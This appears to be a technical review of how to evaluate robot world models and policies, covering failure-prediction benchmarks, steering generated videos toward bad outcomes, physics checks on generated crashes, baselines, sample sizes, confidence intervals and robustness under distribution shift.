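A world model that shows success where a real robot would fail is poorly suited to red-teaming. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this error with 335 recorded episodes of robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. The world model receives the first image and the recorded actions, then generates the whole episode. In one example, the real gripper closes without catching the fruit, but in the generated episode it lifts the fruit.

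The benchmark scores arm and object motion separately, from 0 to 100, by how closely each follows its real path. Over the first 30 seconds of episodes where people controlled an AgiBot G2 robot, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. All seven models in the study scored higher for the arm than for the object. The actions largely determine where the arm goes, whereas the object's path depends on contact, which the model has to predict.

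A separate score records whether the generated outcome matches the real one. In one episode, a model followed the arm well, scoring 80.8 for alignment, but scored 0 for the outcome because a drawer that the real robot had closed stayed open in the generated video. Another video correctly showed the gripper holding a towel, although the arm and towel had taken the wrong path to get there.

About 40% of the attempts in the human-made robot and human-hand recordings fail, compared with about 20% in the AgiBot training data. A model that showed every attempt in those recordings succeeding would therefore be correct about 60% of the time. The best model scored 60.3 for outcomes over full AgiBot episodes. The two numbers are only loosely comparable, because the benchmark checks several details of each outcome, but their similarity is a reason for evaluators to report failed attempts separately.

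Recorded failures are particularly demanding for models trained on demonstrations. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, describe such a model's prediction as the product of two factors:

$$p(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}, \text{actions}) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}) \times p_{\text{residual}}(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}, \text{actions}).$$

If nearly every training video of a gripper above a fruit ends with the fruit in the gripper, the first factor strongly favours success. The second factor has to outweigh this based on a small difference in the actions, such as a grip that closes two centimetres too far to the left. Yang and colleagues call the resulting tendency to predict success "optimism bias". *WorldGuide* (2026) used partly trained policies to collect failures, and reports that many of the real-world ones looked almost identical to successes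 until a critical moment such as a missed grasp.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *World Models Dream of Success* that a lack of failures in the training data causes much of the problem. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip, executed the altered versions, and trained existing models on the true outcomes. Before this training, a model gave high success values to 80% of 484 held-out failures in simulation. Four models trained with the altered demonstrations did so for 30% to 43%. On a physical robot arm, the number of failures that were predicted to look like successes fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

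A test set also needs successes, because a model that always predicts failure will score well on failures alone. On one group of longer tasks, Xu and colleagues' models had learned to expect failure whether or not an attempt succeeded. They gave high values to only 2.5% of the failures, but they also rated about 99% of the successful attempts as failures.

### Steering a world model towards bad outcomes

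The same action can have several outcomes. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans onto a table, the beans may or may not spill, and a single generated video shows only one possibility. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, search for the bad one. Once the scene and the actions are fixed, the random noise from which many video models start determines the whole video. StressDream leaves the model and the actions alone and adjusts the starting noise $n$ step by step:

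$$n_{k+1} = n_k + \eta\,\nabla_n\big[\,\mathcal{C}_{\text{event}} + \mathcal{C}_{\text{typical}}\,\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. To compute $\mathcal{C}_{\text{event}}$, a vision-language model watches the video and judges whether it shows a named event, such as spilled beans. The term is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

The other term, $\mathcal{C}_{\text{typical}}$, keeps the noise similar to what the model received in training. Without it, the search can reach noise that produces nonsense. The noise in their robot model consists of 57,600 random numbers, and the length of such a vector is almost always within 3 of $\sqrt{57{,}600} = 240$. The term penalises other lengths and regular patterns in the noise.

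Seo and colleagues first tested StressDream on a simulated car whose steering reverses at random in 20% of time steps. They knew the car's dynamics, so they could calculate which of 5,000 action sequences might lead into a forbidden area. StressDream found most of the possible failures and raised few false alarms. Without $\mathcal{C}_{\text{typical}}$, it also generated failures that were impossible under the car's dynamics. Random sampling rarely raised false alarms but missed many possible failures.

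Seo and colleagues then tested steering on recordings of 100 real failures by a robot arm. Steering raised the share that the world model reproduced as failures from 54% to 94%. Because all 100 recordings were failures, this figure doesn't measure how often steering would make a safe action look like a failure. The training results are better evidence that the steered failures are informative. A robot policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71% when the researchers gave less weight to demonstrations that failed in steered videos.

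Steering can find only outcomes that the model can generate. A driving model that had not been trained on collisions did not produce them even when Seo and colleagues steered it towards one. They present this as a sign that the method stays within plausible outcomes, though they acknowledge that "plausible" means plausible according to the model, which may be physically wrong. The result also means that a search that finds no crashes may reflect a gap in the training data rather than a safe driving policy.

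### Checking generated collisions against physical law

Physical laws offer a check that needs no recording of the true outcome. CrashTwin, a benchmark from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, applies them to generated car crashes. Its software reconstructs the vehicles' paths in three dimensions and compares their motion in the quarter-second before and after impact. With mass $m_i$, velocity $v_i^-$ before the crash and $v_i^+$ after it, and total kinetic energy $E^-$ and $E^+$, two of the measures are

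$$J_p = \frac{\big\|\sum_i m_i v_i^+ - \sum_i m_i v_i^-\big\|}{\sum_i m_i \|v_i^-\|}, \qquad J_E = \max\Big(0, \frac{E^+ - E^-}{E^-}\Big).$$

$J_p$ measures the change in total momentum, which should be close to zero over such a short time. $J_E$ is positive only if the crash creates kinetic energy. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits an identical parked car. If both move on together at 5 m/s, both measures are 0. If the first car stops and the second leaves at 12 m/s, momentum has grown by 20% and kinetic energy by 44%, so $J_p = 0.20$ and $J_E = 0.44$.

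But if the first car passes through the second, its speed never changes and both measures are again 0. Obeying conservation laws is therefore necessary for a realistic crash but not sufficient. The benchmark also tracks each vehicle's rotation, identity and appearance.

| Source of the videos | Momentum error $J_p$ | Energy gain $J_E$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original crash videos | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Cosmos-Predict2-14B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
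| Hailuo 2.3 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| SkyReel-1.3B | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In one Veo 3.1 video, two vehicles nearly stop at impact and then accelerate again, although the individual frames look coherent. Most of the original crash videos come from a simulator that enforces rigid-body physics, so their errors of 0.31 and 0.25 probably reflect mistakes in the reconstruction as well as outside forces such as friction. Those values, rather than zero, are the fair baseline for the generated videos. A video without a detectable collision receives a fixed 1.0 on both measures, so SkyReel's scores near 1 probably mean that most of its videos contained no detectable crash, which is a different fault from showing a crash with the wrong physics. Chen and colleagues also tested Hailuo and Veo on fewer scenes than the other two models.

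### Telling a plausible failure from an artefact

When a simulated robot fails, the order of events is a useful first clue to whether the policy or the world model is at fault. If the gripper closes beside a clearly visible cup, the policy has probably made a mistake. If the cup vanishes before the gripper closes, the world model has failed, and the episode can't be used to judge the policy. The scoring guide in *RoboWorld* (2026) accounts for such breakdowns, giving a 1 if the model breaks down during the approach and a 3 if it does so at the moment of contact. But a score of 4 can mean either a near miss by the policy or a later breakdown of the model, so it is better to record the cause separately.

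Testers can then regenerate the same episode with new starting noise, and run the policy in the unedited scene. A failure that also occurs in the unedited scene was not caused by the edit. A failure that appears in only one of many repetitions may be an artefact, or it may be a rare but real outcome of the kind StressDream looks for. Repetition can't distinguish the two, so testers need to check the failure in a trusted simulator or on a real robot.

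Successful episodes need the same scrutiny as failed ones. If testers discard every failure that looks artificial but accept every success, false successes will stay in the results and make the policy look safer than it is.

### Whether failures exist and how often they occur

One failure confirmed on a real robot proves that the policy can fail in that way. It does not show how often this will happen. The failure rate in use depends on how common each scene $s$ is:

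$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{failure} \mid s).$$

Red-teaming replaces $P(s)$, the distribution of scenes in ordinary use, with scenes the testers choose. Steering the world model also replaces $P(\text{failure} \mid s)$, the chance of failure in a given scene, with the worst outcome the testers can find. If they try 200 scenes and confirm 30 failures, the 15% failure rate applies only to those scenes and doesn't estimate how often the policy fails in ordinary use. For example, if scissors lie on the laptop in one of every 10,000 requests to close it, and the policy always closes the laptop on them, the fault affects 0.01% of requests, though it may still be worth fixing.

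A world model's predictions can be wrong even on ordinary scenes. On the simulated two-armed tasks, the models that Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested gave estimates of how often policies made planning and execution errors that were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. Two runs of the simulator differed by only 6 points. The models also failed to predict sharp drops in reliability. When a bottle was turned by another 20 degrees, one policy's success in the simulator fell from 100% to 0%, but four of the seven models predicted an improvement. The models predicted too small a change in 400 of 420 such comparisons, but the researchers had selected pairs of scenes with a large drop, so this doesn't show that models understate the effect of scene changes in general.

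To estimate how often a robot fails, evaluators need scenes sampled from its actual working conditions and enough real trials to correct the world model's errors. For driving, accident records can supply some of this data. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares generated crashes with real ones by type, reaction time and point of impact. A close match shows that the mix of generated crashes is realistic. To estimate how many crashes a car will have per million kilometres, evaluators also need records of journeys that ended safely.

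## Choosing the baseline and sample size, and reading the averages

A success rate under shift means little until the evaluator compares it with a baseline, the success rate without the shift. The Push-T scores from the stable-worldmodel platform show how much the choice of baseline matters. In February 2026, Maes and colleagues published DINO-WM's success rates under 13 separate changes to the scene. In May, they repeated those scores, added scores for LeWorldModel and PLDM, and used a different baseline.

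### The same scores beside two baselines

The table gives the May version, in percent.

| Changed factor | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Colour of the goal marker | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| Colour of the dot | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Colour of the block | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Colour of the canvas | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Size of the goal marker | 26 | 18 | 14 |
| Size of the dot | 22 | 18 | 4 |
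| Size of the block | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Angle of the goal marker | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| Angle of the dot | 14 | 22 | 12 |
| Position of the goal marker | 32 | 18 | 4 |
| Shape of the dot | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Shape of the block | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Velocity of the dot | 16 | 16 | 14 |

In February, the DINO-WM column had a baseline of 94.0%. Against that baseline, changing the dot's colour lowers the score by 76 percentage points, and even the mildest change lowers it by 74. Against the May baseline, the colour change produces a drop of 2 points.

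The two baselines differ in where the starts and goals came from. The 94% is for expert demonstrations, while the May scores use trajectories from a policy that acts at random. All 13 DINO-WM scores are identical in the two versions, so the February ones almost certainly used random trajectories too. The February comparison therefore changed two things at once:

$$94 - 18 = \underbrace{(94 - 20)}_{\text{new source of starts and goals}} + \underbrace{(20 - 18)}_{\text{new colour}}.$$

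LeWorldModel is still sensitive to colour after the correction. With random trajectories in both conditions, its success rate falls from 50.8% to 12% when the dot changes colour.

The May baseline doesn't show that DINO-WM is robust to colour, because a success rate of only 20% can fall by at most 20 percentage points. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the robotics group TRI LBM Team (2025) set the difficulty of its tasks to aim for success rates of about 50%, where differences between methods are easiest to see. A better test of DINO-WM would use expert starts and goals and compare success rates with and without the new colour.

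### The effect of the policy that produced the test data

Comparing the May baselines with the same models' scores on expert trajectories, given earlier, shows how much the source of the starts and goals affects the scores.

| Model | Expert trajectories | Random trajectories | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 94% | 50.8% | 43.2 |
| DINO-WM | 92% | 20.0% | 72.0 |
| PLDM | 78% | 50.8% | 27.2 |

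On random trajectories, PLDM catches up with LeWorldModel, and DINO-WM falls far behind both. Colours, shapes and sizes are unchanged, but random movement leaves the dot and the block in arrangements that are rare in expert data. Some of the drop in performance may also come from goals that are harder for any model.

The baseline can also be uncertain. DINO-WM's success rate on random trajectories is 12.0% in the February text and 20.0% in the May text. If each figure comes from 50 episodes, that is 6 successes against 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. But with a baseline of 12%, seven of the 13 changes would seem to improve DINO-WM.

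An evaluator should change only one thing between the baseline and the test, keeping the starts, goals, planner, step limit and success rule the same. This usually rules out borrowing a baseline from another paper. For example, Maes and colleagues stopped each DINO-WM episode after 50 steps, while the original DINO-WM evaluation had no such limit. To study two changes together, such as random trajectories and a new colour, the evaluator needs to test all four combinations, because a new colour may do more harm in an unfamiliar arrangement than in a familiar one.

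### How precise each score is

Maes and colleagues don't state how many episodes they ran for each factor score, but it was probably 50. All 39 scores are even percentages, as expected with 50 episodes, where each success adds 2 points. With 100 episodes, some odd percentages would almost certainly appear. The baseline of 50.8% can't come from 50 episodes, but it matches 130 successes in 256, and they used 256 trajectories in each regime of their prediction-error analysis. DINO-WM's 20.0% matches 10 successes in 50 but doesn't match any count out of 256.

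A confidence interval shows how far the true success rate could plausibly be from the observed one. For a success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ episodes, the 95% Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for robot training trials, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Unlike the simpler textbook formula, it never extends below 0% or above 100%. The episode counts below are the inferred ones.

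| Result | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, baseline | 10 of 50 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
| DINO-WM, new dot colour | 9 of 50 | 18% | 10% to 31% |
| LeWorldModel, baseline | 130 of 256 | 50.8% | 45% to 57% |
| LeWorldModel, new dot colour | 6 of 50 | 12% | 6% to 24% |

LeWorldModel's two intervals are far apart, while DINO-WM's are almost the same. DINO-WM's 2-point loss is a difference of one episode, so the data are compatible with a considerable drop, no change or an improvement.

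Many robotics results rest on even fewer trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands. Among the 39 with a reported number of real trials per condition, the most common number was ten. Five successes in ten trials give an interval from 24% to 76%.

### How many episodes to run

The number of episodes depends on the smallest fall the evaluator wants to detect. For a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with separate episodes in each condition, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (the power of the test), the number per condition is

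$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}, \qquad \bar p = \frac{p_1+p_2}{2}.$$

| Fall in success rate | Episodes per condition |
|---|---|
| 50.8% to 12% | 22 |
| 20% to 10% | about 200 |
| 20% to 18% | about 6,000 |

With 50 episodes per condition, an evaluator would miss a fall from 20% to 10% about 70% of the time. A finding of "no significant effect" is therefore of little use unless the evaluator also gives the smallest effect the test could have detected.

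The TRI LBM Team ran 200 episodes in simulation, or 50 on real robots, for nearly every combination of task, policy and condition. Abuelsamen suggests 40 trials per factor to rank the factors roughly, but 101 per factor and another 101 for the baseline before claiming that a particular factor does harm. Samples of 101 are more than enough to detect LeWorldModel's large losses, but they would detect a fall from 20% to 10% only about half the time.

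Extra baseline episodes are worthwhile when many factors share one baseline, because an error in the baseline affects every comparison. A standard rule for this design is to multiply the number of episodes per factor by the square root of the number of factors. With 13 factors and 50 episodes each, the baseline would get about 180 episodes.

Trials on a physical robot take more time and labor than Push-T episodes. An evaluator can reduce the number of trials by grading partial success, for instance by how close the block ends to its goal. The evaluator can also use a sequential test, which allows checking the results as they arrive and stopping once they are clear. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines the two methods to compare robot policies. Abuelsamen cites a case in which detecting a difference took 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 with a continuous score. The sequential test has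 to correct for the repeated checks, because stopping an ordinary test as soon as it looks significant produces too many false positives.

### Pairing the episodes

For purely visual factors, running the same episodes with and without the change can also reduce the number needed. Episodes that succeed both times or fail both times reveal nothing about the change. The test (McNemar's) uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ. If $\psi$ is the share of such pairs and $d$ the fall in success rate, the number of pairs needed is approximately

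$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - d^2}\big)^2}{d^2}.$$

Suppose the success rate falls from 20% to 10%, and the change only ever turns successes into failures. Then the share of pairs that differ, $\psi$, is 0.10, and 77 pairs are enough. If success under the change is unrelated to success without it, $\psi = 0.26$ and the evaluator needs about 200 pairs, so pairing does not reduce the sample size. A small pilot run can show which case is closer. Abuelsamen's figure of 57 pairs for a 20-point difference assumes that 30% of pairs differ, and he notes that the literature does not report this value.

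The stable-worldmodel platform accepts a list of trajectories and starting steps, so an evaluator can use the same episodes in every condition. A paired test also needs the outcome of each episode. The published percentages alone don't show whether the 9 DINO-WM successes with a new dot colour include any of the 10 baseline successes.

### Training seeds and repeated comparisons

The intervals so far describe one trained model. Training it again with another random seed could change the result, and the ImageNet experiment by D'Amour and colleagues showed that results can vary much more between seeds under distribution shift. The TRI LBM Team states that its uncertainty estimates leave out this variation. Neither version of the Push-T table gives a spread across training runs.

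If an evaluator trains $M$ models and runs $n$ episodes on each, the variance of the average success rate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Mn},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true success rate across training seeds. Take $p = 20\%$ and $\sigma = 8$ points. Running 250 episodes on one model gives a standard error of 8.4 points, and 50 episodes on each of five models gives 4.4. The total number of episodes is the same, but more episodes on one model can't reduce the first term. Training seeds matter for a claim about a training method. A company that wants to know whether one particular saved model is safe to use can ignore them.

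"Seed" can also refer to the episodes. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) distinguishes rollout seeds, which set the starting conditions, from the seeds used to train the policy. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) tested a planner with LeWorldModel and PLDM, using four seeds of 50 episodes each. On a navigation task with a locked door, PLDM averaged 56.0% with a standard deviation of 12.3 points. With 50 episodes per seed, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points. The rest could reflect real differences between the seeds, but four seeds are too few to be sure.

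Testing many factors makes false alarms more likely. If none of 13 changes had an effect and the evaluator tested each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{13} \approx 49\%$, assuming independent tests. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.4% for each factor. The p-value for LeWorldModel's fall after the change of dot colour is well below this threshold.

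The correction matters more for comparisons between models. On dot shape, the difference between PLDM's 52% and LeWorldModel's 26% has a p-value of about 0.8%, treating the episodes as separate. That would be convincing if the evaluator had planned to test only this factor. But it is the largest of 13 differences and misses the corrected threshold, so the comparison is worth repeating with new episodes before anyone relies on it.

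### What an average hides

Averaged over the 13 factors, LeWorldModel and PLDM come out exactly equal:

$$\text{LeWorldModel: } \frac{14+12+22+6+26+22+20+20+14+32+26+12+16}{13} = \frac{242}{13} = 18.6\%,$$

$$\text{PLDM: } \frac{10+8+18+6+18+18+18+24+22+18+52+14+16}{13} = \frac{242}{13} = 18.6\%.$$

PLDM and LeWorldModel tie on average, but PLDM scores twice as high on dot shape, while LeWorldModel leads by 32% to 18% on the position of the goal marker. The goal-marker difference is weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about 11% of the time. The tie depends on dot shape, without which LeWorldModel would lead the average by 18.0% to 15.8%.

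Grouping the scores by object is more informative.

| Changed object | Factors | LeWorldModel | PLDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal marker | 4 | 23.0% | 17.5% |
| Dot | 5 | 18.0% | 23.2% |
| Block | 3 | 18.0% | 16.7% |
| Canvas | 1 | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Each overall average rests on about 650 episodes, so its margin of error is only about 3 points. But the mix of changes it averages over may never occur in use. Colour counts four times as much as velocity only because the platform has four colour factors. An evaluator who knows how often each change occurs in use can weight the scores to match. If a user's robot switches between tools of different shapes and nothing else changes, only the dot-shape row is relevant.

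Averages over tasks have the same weakness. The TRI LBM Team found that policies pretrained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on one did better overall than policies trained on one task from scratch. In simulation, however, training from scratch did significantly better on one of the 16 tasks. Under distribution shift, it again did significantly better on one task, but a different one.

### Absolute drop, relative drop and score under shift

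Let $b$ be the baseline and $s$ the score under shift. The absolute drop is $b - s$, and the relative drop is $(b-s)/b$, the net share of the original successes lost under the shift. When two models have the same baseline, as LeWorldModel and PLDM do, ranking them by either drop gives the same order as ranking them by score. When the baselines differ, the order can change. In the table, LeWorldModel's figure comes before the slash and DINO-WM's after it.

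| Changed factor | Score under shift | Absolute drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the goal marker | 32% / 4% | 18.8 / 16.0 | 37% / 80% |
| Colour of the block | 22% / 18% | 28.8 / 2.0 | 57% / 10% |
| Colour of the dot | 12% / 18% | 38.8 / 2.0 | 76% / 10% |
| Average of all 13 | 18.6% / 12.9% | 32.2 / 7.1 | 63% / 35% |

When the goal marker moves, LeWorldModel has the higher score and the smaller relative drop, but DINO-WM has the smaller absolute drop. When the block changes colour, LeWorldModel has the higher score, but DINO-WM has the smaller drop by both measures. When the dot changes colour, DINO-WM does better on all three measures. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, but even if the same percentages came from a million episodes, the model that ranks first would still depend on the measure in the first two cases.

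Even the relative drop depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. When the goal marker is moved, LeWorldModel's failures rise from 49.2% to 68%, a relative increase of 38%, and DINO-WM's failures rise from 80% to 96%, a relative increase of 20%. Counting failures therefore makes DINO-WM look more robust, even though its relative loss of successes is more than twice as large.

The choice of measure should depend on the claim. Someone choosing a model for changed conditions needs the score under shift. The absolute drop gives the number of extra failures to expect per 100 episodes after a change. The relative drop helps to compare tasks of different difficulty, but it becomes unstable when the baseline is low. DINO-WM's relative drop for the moved goal marker, for example, falls from 80% to 67% if February's 12% is used as the baseline. Abuelsamen recommends printing both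 success rates, with their intervals, beside any ratio, which lets readers calculate either drop.

### Relative drops in a current paper

*DRILL* (Kang, Luo et al., 2026) trains a world model to improve the robot policy that learns inside it, rather than to predict pixels accurately. The paper compares a lightweight version of its method, DRILL-VWI, and a full version, DRILL-IMG, with two earlier methods, RLVR-World and WMPO. It tests robustness by changing the scenes in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, in four ways. On average, success falls in relative terms by 18.6% for DRILL-IMG, 21.3% for DRILL-VWI, 25.6% for RLVR-World and 30.2% for WMPO.

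The paper's robustness table contains only relative drops. The last two columns below are estimates of the absolute figures for a change of pose, one of the four changes, assuming the drops are measured from the LIBERO scores in the paper's main results.

| Method | Score without shift | Relative drop | Implied score under shift | Implied absolute drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMPO | 64.2% | 27.6% | 46.5% | 17.7 |
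| RLVR-World | 70.8% | 24.1% | 53.7% | 17.1 |
| DRILL-VWI | 76.1% | 18.0% | 62.4% | 13.7 |
| DRILL-IMG | 81.3% | 18.9% | 65.9% | 15.4 |

Kang, Luo and colleagues describe DRILL-VWI as slightly ahead here and suggest that this kind of change favours the simpler method because the relevant part of the task is short. But DRILL-IMG's success rate under the changed pose would still be about 3.5 points higher. The difference in relative drop is only 0.9 points, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.7, so it may be due to chance. The average over the four changes is more reliable because DRILL-IMG comes first on all three measures under the same assumption.

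## Why robustness to one shift does not establish robustness to others

A world model that does well under one shift can still fail under another. In the Push-T comparisons, SlotContrast-WM kept a high success rate when objects changed colour but failed, like every other model in the study, when their shapes changed.

One counterexample doesn't show how often it is wrong to infer robustness to other shifts from robustness to one. The inference works only if models that do well under the tested shift also do well under the untested ones. This must hold even among models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data, or the shifted benchmark would add nothing to an ordinary test. The tested shift must also expose the shortcuts that would fail under the other shifts, and the developers must not have fitted the model to the tested shift.

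Checking these conditions requires testing many models on many shifts. Researchers have collected such data for image classifiers, but not yet for world models. Most of the evidence in this section therefore concerns image classifiers, and applying it to world models is an extrapolation.

### Altered images and new photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic shifts, which alter existing images with blur, simulated fog or an adversarial search. Others were natural shifts, which use unmodified photographs. One is ImageNetV2, a new set that reproduces the original ImageNet test set.

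Accurate models tend to do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from accuracy. They fitted a curve $\beta$ to 78 standard models, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a model's ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats this expectation:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

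In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. If standard models with the same unshifted accuracies typically score 68% and 80% under the shift, the first model has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second has −4 points, although the second scores higher under the shift.

Robustness to synthetic shifts barely predicted robustness to new photographs. Across the models outside the standard group, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, was a better predictor than the average over all corruptions, but training on brightness changes did not make models much more robust to new photographs.

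Robustness to one natural shift did not guarantee robustness to another either. Models trained to resist pixel attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a video test that scores the worst of several similar frames, but little or none on ImageNetV2. Even on the video test, this training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points. Their effective robustness was positive only because their ordinary accuracy was so low that the curve predicted an even worse result.

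Only training on larger and more varied data helped under several natural shifts, and the gains were small. At best, the drop on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points. These figures describe models from 2020, but they are still evidence that two tests of "robustness" can measure nearly unrelated properties.

### When ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

The best support for inferring robustness to one shift from robustness to another comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy under a shift against its accuracy on an ordinary test, using the probit scale on both axes to stretch differences near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy perfectly.

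| Ordinary test | Shifted test | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Newly collected photographs | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, a set of small images | Newly collected images | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with simulated fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects | New lighting and textures | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with random noise | 0.44 |

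If several shifts each follow such a line, a model that does well under one will usually do well under the others. But a model on the line has no effective robustness, so its shifted score can mostly be predicted from its ordinary test score. Accuracy can also drop sharply for every model even when they all fall close to the line.

The linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy did not hold for Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images whose shifted test images come from another hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the ordinary test scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the shifted test.

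A simplified classifier shows why a line can appear. Suppose there are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and each class's inputs are spread around the point $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier picks the class from the sign of $\theta \cdot x$, where $\theta$ has length 1. Its accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift replace $\mu$ with $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now plain numbers, and let it multiply $\sigma$ by $\gamma$. Then

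$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

The first term is the same straight line for every classifier, but the second depends on how the shift $\Delta$ lines up with the classifier's learned $\theta$. If $\Delta$ points in a random direction in 100,000 dimensions, $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically about 0.003, so all the classifiers stay close to the line. An adversary who knows $\theta$ can choose $\Delta = -\theta$, making the product −1. With $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = \sigma = 1$, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy scores about 82% under the random shift and 65% under the adversarial one.

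In this model, the line depends on the shift being unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. An adversarial search violates that condition, as does a shift that reverses a cue all the classifiers learned from the same training data.

### When more accurate models do worse

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real cases in which accuracy on shifted data falls as ordinary accuracy rises. They started with ten networks trained on Camelyon17 that differed only in random seed. They then retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds for one to ten rounds, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all ten networks, longer retraining came with slightly higher ordinary accuracy and lower accuracy at the new hospital.

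The range of ordinary accuracies was narrow, so Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers with an extra penalty for relying on the same features as one another. These classifiers covered a wider range and made the trade-off obvious, but many were ones that no developer would normally train, which weakens this part of the evidence. However, the team tested five other datasets using standard methods without the penalty and found inverse relations of varying strength in four.

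They argue that earlier studies missed the trade-off because of the models those studies compared. When they plotted all ten networks on one chart, using only the classifiers retrained for ten rounds, the inverse relation disappeared. The table gives their interpretation of the patterns such a chart can show.

| Pattern across models | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Both accuracies rise together | The shift is mild |
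| Ordinary accuracy is similar, shifted accuracy varies widely | The training data leave open which features a model uses (underspecification) |
| Every model does badly under the shift | The shift is too severe for the training to transfer |
| No clear trend | Underspecification, with more variation in ordinary accuracy |
| Shifted accuracy falls as ordinary accuracy rises | Training rewards features that mislead under the shift |

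The last pattern also means that developers who keep the version with the best ordinary accuracy will discard the versions that perform best under the shift.

### A predictor that relies on the background

A small invented example can produce both the rising and the falling line. A model has to predict whether a gentle push will move a block, which depends on the block's weight. The block's material indicates the right answer in 80% of scenes, because some metal blocks are hollow. The table's colour indicates the right answer in 95% of training scenes, because the lab usually put heavy blocks on the dark table.

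One predictor uses only the material, another uses only the table, and a third picks one of the two cues at random in each scene. The material is equally reliable on both tables.

| Test | Scenes where the table gives the right answer | Material only | Mixed | Table only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 80% | 87.5% | 95% |
| New camera, same habit in the lab | 90% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Table chosen at random | 50% | 80% | 65% | 50% |
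| Habit reversed | 10% | 80% | 45% | 10% |

The predictor that uses only the table gets the best score on the new-camera test but fails almost completely when the habit reverses. The new-camera test is a real shift, because every image looks different, but it leaves the cue intact.

Let $w$ be the share of scenes in which a predictor follows the table, and $q$ the share in which the table gives the right answer. The predictor's accuracy is $0.8 + w(q - 0.8)$. On the ordinary test, where $q = 0.95$, this is $0.8 + 0.15w$. Eliminating $w$ gives

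$$\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} = 0.8 + \frac{q - 0.8}{0.15}\,\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}} - 0.8\big).$$

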